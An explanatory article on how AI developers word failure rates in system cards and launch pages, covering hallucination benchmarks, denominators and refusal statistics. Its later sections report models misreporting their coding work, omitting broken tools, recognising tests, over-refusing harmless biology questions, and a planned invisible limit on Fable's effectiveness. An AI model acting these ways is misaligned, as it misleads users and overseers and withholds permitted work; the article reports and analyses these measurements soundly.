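# How AI developers word known failure rates in system cards, product pages and terms of service

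## What is a failure rate, and where do developers disclose it?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get facts wrong, make things up and sometimes refuse harmless requests. Developers test for these failures before releasing a model and publish some of the results. A failure rate is the share of a stated set of cases in which a model fails in a stated way, such as three wrong answers per hundred questions. A claim that a new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one is not a failure rate, because readers cannot work out from it how often either model is wrong.

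### Five kinds of document

The model card comes from an academic paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a one- or two-page record, similar to the datasheets for electronic components. Their template has nine sections, from intended use to caveats. Developers should explain their choice of measures, identify the test data, break the results down by group and condition, and give confidence intervals (the range of true rates compatible with a test result). The sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives four error rates, each with its own denominator (the number of cases one divides by). The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that the program misses, while the false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" verdicts that are wrong. Mitchell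 and colleagues recommended publishing all four because people care about different errors. For example, the operator of a surveillance camera wants few misses, while the people walking past want few false alarms. They also admitted that a card depends on the integrity of its creator, and doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones.

Of the large developers, Google has stayed closest to the model card format. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page offers "simple, structured overviews" of each model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) opens with the purpose, which is to give developers who build on the model essential information, including "known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance". Fortune reported in 2025 that one AI governance expert called the safety information in the six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager".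 *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) notes that the readers of model cards are often developers themselves. Its review of published cards and earlier studies of them found few descriptions of what makes a model more or less accurate, although the original template has a section for this.

The system card began at Meta. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) proposed a document about the whole product: its components, how they interact and how they use people's data. Meta wrote its cards for the public, to "educate our users", as Green and Procope put it in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for a much more technical document, a long report on the tests they ran on a new model and the safeguards they put around it. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6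 System Card* (2026) as "a detailed report" of its work on the model's risks. The word "system" still matters because releases of the same model can have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two releases of one model, and only Fable has the extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Fable may therefore refuse a harmless question near those subjects that Mythos would answer.

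Outside researchers, regulators, journalists and corporate buyers read system cards. For everyone else, Anthropic (2026) summarizes its cards in plain language on a web page called the Transparency Hub. Developers don't name these documents consistently. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for an image classifier alongside system cards for larger products, and in *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) count Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" as system cards under a different name. They found no standard for what a system card should contain or how it should be formatted.

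People who only use a chatbot are more likely to see the other three documents. A launch page is the announcement on the developer's website, meant to win customers. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, OpenAI promises unmatched speed, accuracy and judgement in demanding professional work, and includes an endorsement from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark. An on-screen warning is the line near the chat box telling users that the assistant can make mistakes. The developer's product staff write it for every user and have room for only a few words. The terms of service are the contract that users accept when they open an account. Lawyers write them with a possible court case in mind, and the terms determine who bears the loss when an answer is wrong.

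### Error, fabrication, over-refusal

A factuality error is a statement that conflicts with facts anyone can check. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates these from faithfulness errors, in which the output conflicts with a document or instruction the user supplied. For example, a summary that misreports a contract is unfaithful to it, however accurate the model's general knowledge is. A closed-book test cannot detect this kind of mistake, because the model must answer from memory, without documents or web search.

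Fabrication, more often called hallucination, is false or invented content that a model presents as true. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the article. The chatbot confidently gave a different wrong title on each of three occasions. A person would call that making things up, but would use a milder word for a date that is off by a year. Most tests cannot distinguish fabrications from other errors, because the grader sees only the wrong answer and not how it arose. In the same article, OpenAI equates a model's error rate with its hallucination rate.

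Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request. Developers test for it by collecting legitimate requests that look sensitive and counting how many the model refuses. Anthropic gave 300 legitimate questions about elections to its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, which refused one (0.33%). Over-refusal differs from abstention, in which the model responds with "I don't know" or declines to guess, and which is often appropriate.

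### What a percentage needs

To interpret a failure rate, readers need to know what counted as a failure, what the denominator was, how the tester chose the cases and configured the model, and who or what graded the responses. Two tests of factual accuracy that appear repeatedly in developers' reports show how much each of these details matters.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It consists of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the testing firm Artificial Analysis's benchmark of the same name, which has 6,000 questions in 42 subjects, hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. The two benchmarks define failure differently. SimpleQA grades answers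 as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model says it is not sure. AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade, partially correct, for an answer that is accurate but not precise enough, such as 25 where the reference answer is 24.8.

The choice of test cases can change a failure rate more than any change to the model. SimpleQA's human annotators kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong, so a high error rate on these questions doesn't estimate how often a model errs in everyday use. For the same reason, OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its hallucination test, built from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, yields much higher rates than production traffic would. For *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become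 too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models were the same. Short questions may also understate a model's error rate. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared 16 models' short and long answers on the same facts, and found that a model can give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong in an account of his life.

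Configuration covers the tools the model may use, how much it reasons before answering, and its standing instructions, known as the system prompt. Jackson and colleagues allow no tools and instruct each model to answer only if it is confident, which encourages them to abstain. The system prompt can have a large effect. In a test of political even-handedness, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing views in 41.4% of cases without a system prompt and 60.2% with the one used on claude.ai. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health tests nearly three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the original runs.

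The grader today is usually another language model. Wei and colleagues read 300 of their ChatGPT grader's verdicts and disagreed with two. The answer key is a bigger concern. When another annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, they traced 28 of the mismatches to faults in the test, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradict each other. They estimated the test's own error rate at about 3%, so even a flawless model would sometimes be marked wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a Google project, cut the set to 1,000 prompts, corrected labels and improved the grader's instructions. Jackson and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models as the grader because its verdicts matched those of human graders better than three alternatives did.

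### One hundred questions, several rates

The denominator is the part of a failure rate that readers most easily overlook. Suppose, for example, that a model gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstains on 15.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Test that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | 25 / 100 | 25% | SimpleQA ("incorrect") |
| Wrong answers among attempts | 25 / (60 + 25) | 29.4% | SimpleQA (the complement of "correct given attempted", here 70.6%) |
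| Wrong answers among responses that are not correct | 25 / (25 + 15) | 62.5% | AA-Omniscience ("hallucination rate") |
| Correct minus wrong, over all questions | (60 − 25) / 100 | 0.35 | SimpleQA (penalty score, with a penalty of 1); AA-Omniscience (multiplied by 100, so 35) |

Every figure in the table describes the same 100 responses. A developer could truthfully report a hallucination rate of 25% or 62.5%, and developers choose different measures. The 62.5% rate is narrower than most people would suppose. It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer, instead of holding back, when it failed to produce the right one. Partial answers complicate this slightly, because AA-Omniscience counts them in the denominator but not in the numerator. If a grader moved five of the 25 wrong answers to "partially correct", the rate would drop from 62.5% to 50% and the net score would rise from 35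 to 40.

Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly (60%) and the share of attempts answered correctly (70.6%), which is 64.9% in this example. They acknowledge that a model can sometimes raise its F-score by guessing. Their alternative is a penalty score, which gives one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and minus *p* for a wrong answer, averaged over all questions. If a model's chance of being right is *q*, an attempt earns *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) on average, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when *q* exceeds *p*/(1 + *p*). That threshold is 50% when *p* is 1 and 90% when *p* is 9. With a penalty of 9, the model in the example would score (60 − 225) / 100, or −1.65, and none of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 would have scored above zero.

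Plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, has no threshold, so a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has one chance in 365 of gaining a point and loses nothing if it is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that fabrication persists in large part because most tests reward a guess over an admission of ignorance and developers optimise their models for the tests. In OpenAI's own SimpleQA figures, the older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, at 24% against 22%. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and was wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%.

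Abstention can also make a weak model look better than a stronger one. In Wei and colleagues' results, Claude 3 Haiku declined three quarters of the questions and answered only 19.6% of all questions wrongly, compared with 36.1% for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But of the questions they attempted, Haiku got 79.4% wrong and Sonnet 55.5%.

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is especially sensitive to this. In the same example, changing one wrong answer to an abstention lowers the rate from 62.5% to 24/40, or 60%. Changing it to a correct answer lowers the rate only to 24/39, or 61.5%, because correct answers are left out of the denominator, so abstaining improves the rate more than answering correctly does. Consistent with this, an earlier edition of the ranking by Artificial Analysis had MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, in first place with a hallucination rate of 1%. The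 net score limits this advantage but does not eliminate it. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would score zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they first tested, though no real model came close to abstaining that often.

In the current edition, a different model leads on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Fable's accuracy and its net score of 46 together imply that it answers about 22% of all questions wrongly, which is roughly two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right.

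## How do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report factual errors and fabrications?

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, alongside its new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, lists among the card's main findings that both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than September's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. A general-knowledge quiz would miss this failure, because a model can get every outside fact right and still mislead the user about its own work. OpenAI tests for ordinary factual errors separately and describes that test in the GPT-6 Astra card.

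### OpenAI's user-flagged conversations

OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged factual errors by earlier models, after removing identifying details. It then calculates the share of the new model's responses that contain any error and the share that repeat the error the user flagged. For example, if a user had flagged a wrong date for a treaty, a new response that gave the right date but invented a signatory would count only toward the first rate.

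OpenAI reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is "significantly less likely" to repeat flagged errors. The gains are largest when the model is set to reason very little before answering. The percentages appear only in a chart, and OpenAI warns that they "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production". When OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the card on 22 September, it used almost the same sentence and another chart.

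OpenAI keeps such percentages out of the card's prose but prints exact figures for other tests that are just as artificial. In one, which it designed to trip models up in workplace software, 3.4% of Astra's runs and 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's had unwanted outcomes. OpenAI also attaches warnings about everyday use to at least seven other tests in the card, on subjects from mental health to coding, and several of those come with figures in the text. There is still a reasonable case for leaving an error rate out of the prose, because people would quote it as ChatGPT's error rate, whatever warning stood beside it.

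The warning covers the absolute rates, but selecting cases that an earlier model got wrong can also skew the comparison between models. If two equally reliable models each fail on five questions in a hundred, three of them the same, then on a test built from the older model's five failures, the older model will fail all five and the newer one three. The newer model will seem to make 40% fewer errors. The effect would be weaker in practice, because a model doesn't always repeat its mistake when it answers the same question again. OpenAI acknowledges this kind of bias in its section on jailbreaks, where it calls the older models' poor results "expected" because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Its section on hallucinations has no similar remark and doesn't specify which earlier models the users had been talking to. Some of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore come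 from the choice of cases.

Users can also flag only the errors they notice. They report a wrong football score within seconds but may never report an invented page reference in a literature review. The test set therefore probably contains too few of the most damaging fabrications, which are plausible enough that nobody checks them.

OpenAI used to publish an error rate closer to what users would see in everyday use. For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, it used prompts representative of real ChatGPT traffic, let the models browse the web, and had another model check the claims in each response. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of responses, compared with 22.0% for the older o3. By July 2026, the system card for GPT-5.6 had a section called "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". The same heading appears in two documents from October, OpenAI's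 *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

OpenAI says in the Astra card that it chose the flagged conversations to capture "especially hallucination-prone cases". It is more explicit about why it made a similar change to its tests of how models handle harmful requests. It added harder cases because the earlier tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that nearly every model scored close to the maximum. It may have chosen harder cases for factual errors for the same reason.

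### The 4.2% on the launch page

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra has a table of alignment results with a row called "Internal hallucination benchmark", which gives 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most readers would assume that Astra makes things up about 4% of the time.

The 4.2% figure probably measures only how often Astra makes misleading claims about its own capabilities, such as saying it can open a file when it has no tool for doing so. Further up the page, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" that looks for such claims, and says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe what it can do. Since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is 2.9, the row in the table very likely reports that evaluation. If so, the 4.2% does not measure how often Astra gets a date or a drug dose wrong.

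OpenAI also changed the figures on launch day. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page. The earliest, from 2:23 p.m. on 3 September, listed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening OpenAI had restored the original figures. The first change barely affected the gap between the models, which went from 8 percentage points to 7.4, but Sol's figure went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times.

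A company spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised that figures changed so close to a launch. A few points of noise hardly matter for a score of 90%, but they are about as large as a failure rate of 4.2%. The table gives no margin of error.

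Readers can't calculate the margin of error themselves either. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details" about this benchmark and omits even the number of test items. With 500 items, a measured rate of 4.2% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4% to 6.0%, which excludes the 2% that OpenAI briefly published. With 5,000 items, the interval would be about 3.6% to 4.8%.

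A note under the tables creates another uncertainty: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." On a mathematics test, this clearly means the best result across the model's reasoning settings. For a failure rate, the maximum would be the worst result, though OpenAI presumably means the best here too. If so, 4.2% is the rate at the setting where Astra failed least, and users on other settings would see more failures.

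### Anthropic's adjective and Google's standing sentence

Anthropic writes in the summary of its Claude Sonnet 5 system card that hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) are "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. The phrase doesn't specify whether the newer model knows more or declines to answer more often. The difference matters because a researcher looking for leads may prefer a model that attempts an answer, while a pharmacist would prefer one that declines when unsure.

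Anthropic has separated the two before. For the Claude 3 model card of March 2024, it graded answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. One test set, 100Q Hard, contained a hundred obscure questions written to draw dubious answers from the Claude 2 models. Claude 3 Opus answered 46.5% of them correctly, nearly twice Claude 2.1's share. Because the questions were designed to be hard for Anthropic's earlier models, the size of the improvement calls for the same caution as with OpenAI's flagged conversations.

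A net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, also combines errors and abstentions in one number. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 on AA-Omniscience. A model could get that score by answering 46% of the questions correctly and abstaining on the rest, or by answering 73% correctly and 27% incorrectly. Only Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy, which Artificial Analysis publishes separately, rules out both possibilities.

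Google's model cards contain a short passage on known limitations. In the 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google wrote that the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations", and also listed limitations in causal understanding, complex logical deduction and counterfactual reasoning. Google repeated the wording about hallucinations in the cards for Gemini 3 Pro later that year and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2026. By the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google had removed the reasoning weaknesses from the passage and warned instead of occasional slowness and timeouts.

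The sentence is accurate for any language model on the market. It applies to Gemini 4 Argon, which has a 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, and would apply equally to a model with a rate of 90%. "May exhibit" is also better suited to a rare side effect than to something that every developer's tests find in every model.

Google does publish factuality scores in a different part of the card. The results table shows that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 72.1% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned-up version of OpenAI's short-question test. The remaining 27.9% combines wrong answers with abstentions, so the error rate could be anything up to that figure. The passage on limitations doesn't mention the table, and readers need to know that SimpleQA Verified measures factual accuracy to connect the two.

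### False reports about the model's own work

As people give AI agents longer tasks, they rely more on the summary at the end. A programmer who gives a model two hours of work will often read only its closing message. If the model writes that all the tests pass when it never ran them, the programmer may ship broken code.

OpenAI's main test for this, Coding Deception, counts misleading statements in the model's final response to a programming task. These include false reports that the model completed an action, checked its work, had access to a tool or still has something running in the background. A second test, Broken Search Tool, gives the model a broken search tool and a question that normally requires a web search. The model fails if it doesn't mention the broken tool in its final message.

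OpenAI gives both results as ratios in the text of the card, with the models at maximum reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol misreports its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, and fails to mention the broken search tool ten times as often. A reader can't tell from "ten times" alone whether the older model failed in 1% of cases or nearly all of them.

OpenAI published the underlying rates for the search test on 29 September, in an appendix about dots, its always-on agents. It had rerun the test to see whether more simulated time would change the model's behaviour, and it included the rates for comparison.

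| Date added to the card | Models compared on the broken search test | How OpenAI words the result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 10 times |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | nearly 16 times |
| 29 September | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 77.8% and 1.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship until September, failed to mention the broken tool in more than three quarters of cases. That rate is far more alarming than "ten times as often" and makes Astra's improvement look more impressive. Astra's rate stayed between 2.5% and 3.3% across time budgets from four minutes to a simulated year.

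The ratio for the same two models also rose from 10 to about 49 within a month. In between, OpenAI revised its alignment tests, though it describes the new versions as only "slightly updated". A ratio can change this much when the smaller rate is close to zero. If GPT-5.6 Sol had also failed 77.8% of the time on the original version, a ratio of 10 would put Astra's failure rate at 7.8%. A drop from 7.8% to 1.6% would multiply the ratio by about five but widen the gap between the models only from 70 percentage points to 76.

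The revision also means that the coding ratios can't be compared with each other. On 22 September OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresents its coding work nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol. The earlier ratio for Astra, the flagship, was "four times", but it came from a different version of the test. The two ratios therefore don't show that the cheaper GPT-6 Sol misleads users half as often as Astra. The appendix has a chart with new scores for all the models, and only those scores can show how they rank.

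These rates should be higher than what ChatGPT users encounter in everyday use. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they tend to elicit dishonesty, and it ran both tests without the standing instructions that its own products include to discourage such behaviour. A company that builds on the model through OpenAI's programming interface and writes its own instructions doesn't have that safeguard unless it adds one.

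On its launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had already listed a related test called Blocker Deception, and the GPT-6.2 card also has a section on it. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting a regression on a page meant to attract customers.

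The news site The New Stack then reported the finding in a headline that called the model "twice as likely to hide coding failures", according to *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026), a post on a small technology blog. Owen points out that the headline doesn't give the comparison model or the underlying rate, and that "doubling a rare event leaves it rare". Doubling a rate of 1.6% would add about one silent failure in sixty tasks, while doubling a rate of 40% would mean the model now hides most of its failures.

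### Hard test sets or everyday rates

The best argument for deliberately hard tests is that they can detect an improvement with far fewer graded responses. Suppose a developer halves its model's error rate and wants to confirm this. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.5% on ordinary requests, the developer would have to grade about 4,700 responses from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If it fell from 40% to 20% on a hard set, about 80 responses from each would be enough. Checking the facts in a long response is slow and expensive, so a research team testing whether a recent change helped will choose the hard set.

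Models also become hard to tell apart on easy tests. The five models OpenAI compared in the main text of the Astra card all scored between 95.1 and 95.6 on HealthBench Consensus, one of the card's health tests. OpenAI believes the wider HealthBench test is close to the point where the remaining differences are noise. It recommends measuring progress with HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models handle clinicians' uses.

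Users need to know how often ordinary answers are wrong. A solicitor who asks an assistant twenty questions a day would get, on average, one wrong answer a day at an error rate of 5%, and one every ten working days at 0.5%. It makes sense to check everything at the higher rate, but perhaps only what goes to court at the lower one. A result from flagged conversations can't inform that decision, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the error rate on those conversations relates to the rate on ordinary ones. Even the relative improvement may not carry over to ordinary conversations, given how OpenAI selected the cases.

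The usual caveat also implies that real rates are lower than test rates. This isn't guaranteed for false reports about a model's own work, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and expects test results to become more misleading over time. Mowshowitz therefore argues that a new model that only matches its predecessor's scores has probably got worse. The worry applies much less to plain factual errors, since a model that doesn't know a date can't produce it by recognising a test, though it could abstain more often or take more care.

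In a test closer to real use, OpenAI replayed 50,319 tasks from its own employees' Codex sessions to forecast how GPT-6 Sol would behave as a coding agent, and labelled the results for misbehaviour. It reports counts as well as percentages. Serious misbehaviour occurred in 42 tasks (0.083%), compared with 66 (0.131%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Milder problems, which include deception and concealed uncertainty, occurred in 14.80% of tasks, down from 19.67%. OpenAI cautions that its engineers' work differs from what customers do. The totals also mix dishonest reports with other faults, such as ignoring instructions. GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 4.76% of the replayed tasks, against 0.75% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which any of the models it compared had shown such awareness, the reduction in serious misbehaviour was about the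 same, at 37%.

OpenAI could measure factual errors the same way, by drawing a random sample of ordinary conversations, having the new model respond, and checking the claims, much as it did for GPT-5. The main difficulty is grader error. Suppose the true error rate is 1% and the grader catches every error but also wrongly flags 2% of the correct responses. The measured rate will be about 3%, and most of the flagged responses will be correct. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to about 2.5%, which looks like an improvement of one sixth. To publish a believable everyday rate, a developer would need to have people recheck a sample of the grader's verdicts, and to report the grader's error rate beside the model's.

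## How do they report refusals of harmless requests?

Refusals are easier to grade than factual errors, because the grader only has to check whether the model answered, not whether each claim is true. Choosing the test requests is harder, because the refusal rate depends heavily on how sensitive the requests sound. A model that answers every question about cooking may still refuse a nurse who asks which painkillers are dangerous to take together.

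### A rate, a change and a chart

Anthropic publishes the rate at which its models decline harmless requests. It tests each model on written prompts that touch on a sensitive subject but deserve an answer, in seven languages and 16 areas of its usage policy, including illegal drugs, disordered eating and targeted violence. In September Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 declined 0% of these prompts through the API, which companies use to connect their own software to the model, and 0.34% (± 0.06%) on claude.ai. The API test had no system prompt, while the claude.ai system prompt includes safety instructions.

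Anthropic prints margins of error, so readers can judge how reliable the figures are. If the margin is the usual 95% interval, 0.06 points on a rate of 0.34% implies about 36,000 graded responses. Fable 5.1's 0% on the API has no margin. On the companion test, which uses harmful prompts, its API margin was 0.73 points, compared with 0.21 for its predecessor, Fable 5, which suggests a run about one-seventh the size. If the run with benign prompts was also that small, at around 5,000 responses, a true refusal rate of up to 0.06% would be compatible with the 0% result. Fable 5 scored 0.01%, so Fable 5.1's lower rate on the API could easily be due to chance.

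Google publishes only the change in refusal rate from the previous model. In the safety table of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the entry for "unjustified refusals" is +1.1 percentage points, where lower is better, so the new model refuses harmless requests more often than Gemini 3.7 Flash did. Just above the table, Google describes the new model as having "low unjustified refusals". Both statements can be true, but nobody outside Google can check without the older model's rate. An increase from 0.5% to 1.6% would more than triple refusals, but users would hardly notice an increase from 20% to 21.1%. Google does not mention the increase in the card's passage on known limitations.

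OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a chart of safety against helpfulness. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's launch-day summary, describes the result as a "Pareto improvement" in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals. This means that the model improved on at least one of the two measures without getting worse on the other. Suppose the old model mishandles 5% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones. A new model with rates of 5% and 3% would be a Pareto improvement, but one with rates of 6% and 1% would not, even if most users preferred it.

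The term "Pareto improvement" is informative because it rules out the easiest way to reduce refusals, which is to make a model more permissive across the board. But it doesn't indicate the size of the improvement. A model whose rate fell from 5% to 4.9% on one measure and stayed level on the other would also qualify.

Readers can make the same comparison with Anthropic's figures. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, refusals of benign prompts on the API fell from 0.01% to 0%, but the share of harmful prompts that the model handled harmlessly also fell, from 96.94% to 94.67%. That is a trade-off, though Anthropic says it grades the harmful prompts conservatively. On claude.ai, refusals of benign prompts fell from 0.59% to 0.34%, while the share of harmful prompts handled harmlessly barely changed, from 99.54% to 99.53%. OpenAI would probably call the claude.ai result a Pareto improvement, allowing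 for measurement error.

### Claude Fable 5, from 0.01% to nearly 100%

A product can refuse requests often even if its underlying model rarely does. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests before Fable answers. They check for requests that involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, building frontier AI models, or copying Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers.

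Anthropic explained in the June system card that the handling of a flagged request depends on how the user reaches the model. In the Claude apps, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice of the switch. The API blocked the request and gave a reason, unless the customer had turned on a fallback to another model. The same classifier decision could therefore leave one person with a slightly weaker answer and another with none. On the launch page, Anthropic called a fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal", which is fair, but because of fallbacks, a count of refusals misses many of the harmless requests that Fable didn't answer.

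Several organisations measured how often Fable 5 failed to answer, and their results differ enormously.

| Who measured | What they counted | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, retest in September | Refusals by the model alone, on the API | Benign test prompts | 0.01% |
| Anthropic, retest in September | Refusals by the model with the claude.ai system prompt | Benign test prompts | 0.59% |
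| Anthropic, at launch | Safeguards triggering | User sessions | Under 5% on average |
| Artificial Analysis | Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 | Tasks in its Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Evaluators on Agents' Last Exam | Refusals, including switches to Opus 4.8 | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Refusals | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The last three rows come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Vals AI is a testing company that, like Artificial Analysis, ranks models on economically valuable work.

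The two lowest rates leave out the classifiers, because Anthropic ran the September test without its production safeguards. In June it had published a claude.ai rate of 0.49% for Fable 5, from a run it said had the classifiers and model switching active. Model switching could keep the safeguards from raising the rate, because if a classifier passes a prompt to Opus 4.8 and Opus answers it, a grader looking for refusals presumably finds none. On a test like this, a product could divert every biology question to a weaker model and still score close to zero. The difference between 0.49% and 0.59% could also be noise, and Anthropic revises the test between cards.

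The launch figure of 5% covers the whole product but is measured per session. A session can contain many requests, and it counts if any of them triggers the safeguards. If every session had 20 requests and triggers fell at random, a rate of 5% per session would mean about one trigger in 390 requests. At the same rate per step, an agent on a 170-step task would have a 35% chance of triggering the safeguards at least once. Task length may therefore explain part of the high rate on Agents' Last Exam, although the evaluators found that the classifiers were also treating science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

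The 5% also includes requests that Anthropic meant to stop, so it isn't the rate at which harmless requests were blocked. Still, most of the triggers were probably mistakes or deliberate over-caution. If one session in a thousand contained a dangerous request and the safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions, at least 39 of every 40 sessions where they triggered would have been harmless.

An average over all users also hides which users are affected. Suppose 3% of sessions are about biology and always trigger a fallback, while 2% of the rest do. The average is then 4.9%, and Anthropic can truthfully write "less than 5%", but a student asking about biology never gets an answer from Fable. Something like this seems to have happened. Near the top of the launch page, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards would "sometimes catch harmless requests". Much further down, it explained that, for now, Fable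 would fall back on "most requests related to biology and chemistry". A biology student who read only the first passage would have expected occasional interruptions.

Artificial Analysis's fallback rate of 8% is higher than Anthropic's average partly because science questions, where most of the fallbacks occurred, make up more of its index than of ordinary use. Vals AI's rate was nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions because the classifiers covered those areas.

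Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall Vals Index score hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. The lost points come from questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly, so Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the set. The refusals therefore matter much more to a laboratory choosing a model than to a company that wants one for general office work.

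A reasonable argument for publishing the model's own rate anyway is that classifiers change often and the model underneath doesn't, so a test without them measures something stable. The Batch says a score without the classifiers describes a version the public can't use, while a score with them describes "a moving target", since Anthropic can retune them at any time. Publishing both rates, and dating the one measured with classifiers, would solve most of this problem. Anthropic dated its June results, calling them a snapshot from early that month.

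### The safeguard that users could not see

The most heated complaints in June were about a much rarer intervention. Anthropic didn't want Fable 5 to speed up rival developers' work on frontier models, for example by helping them design training systems. It planned for Fable to answer such requests with its effectiveness deliberately limited, rather than blocking them or using a fallback. Anthropic wrote in the original system card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

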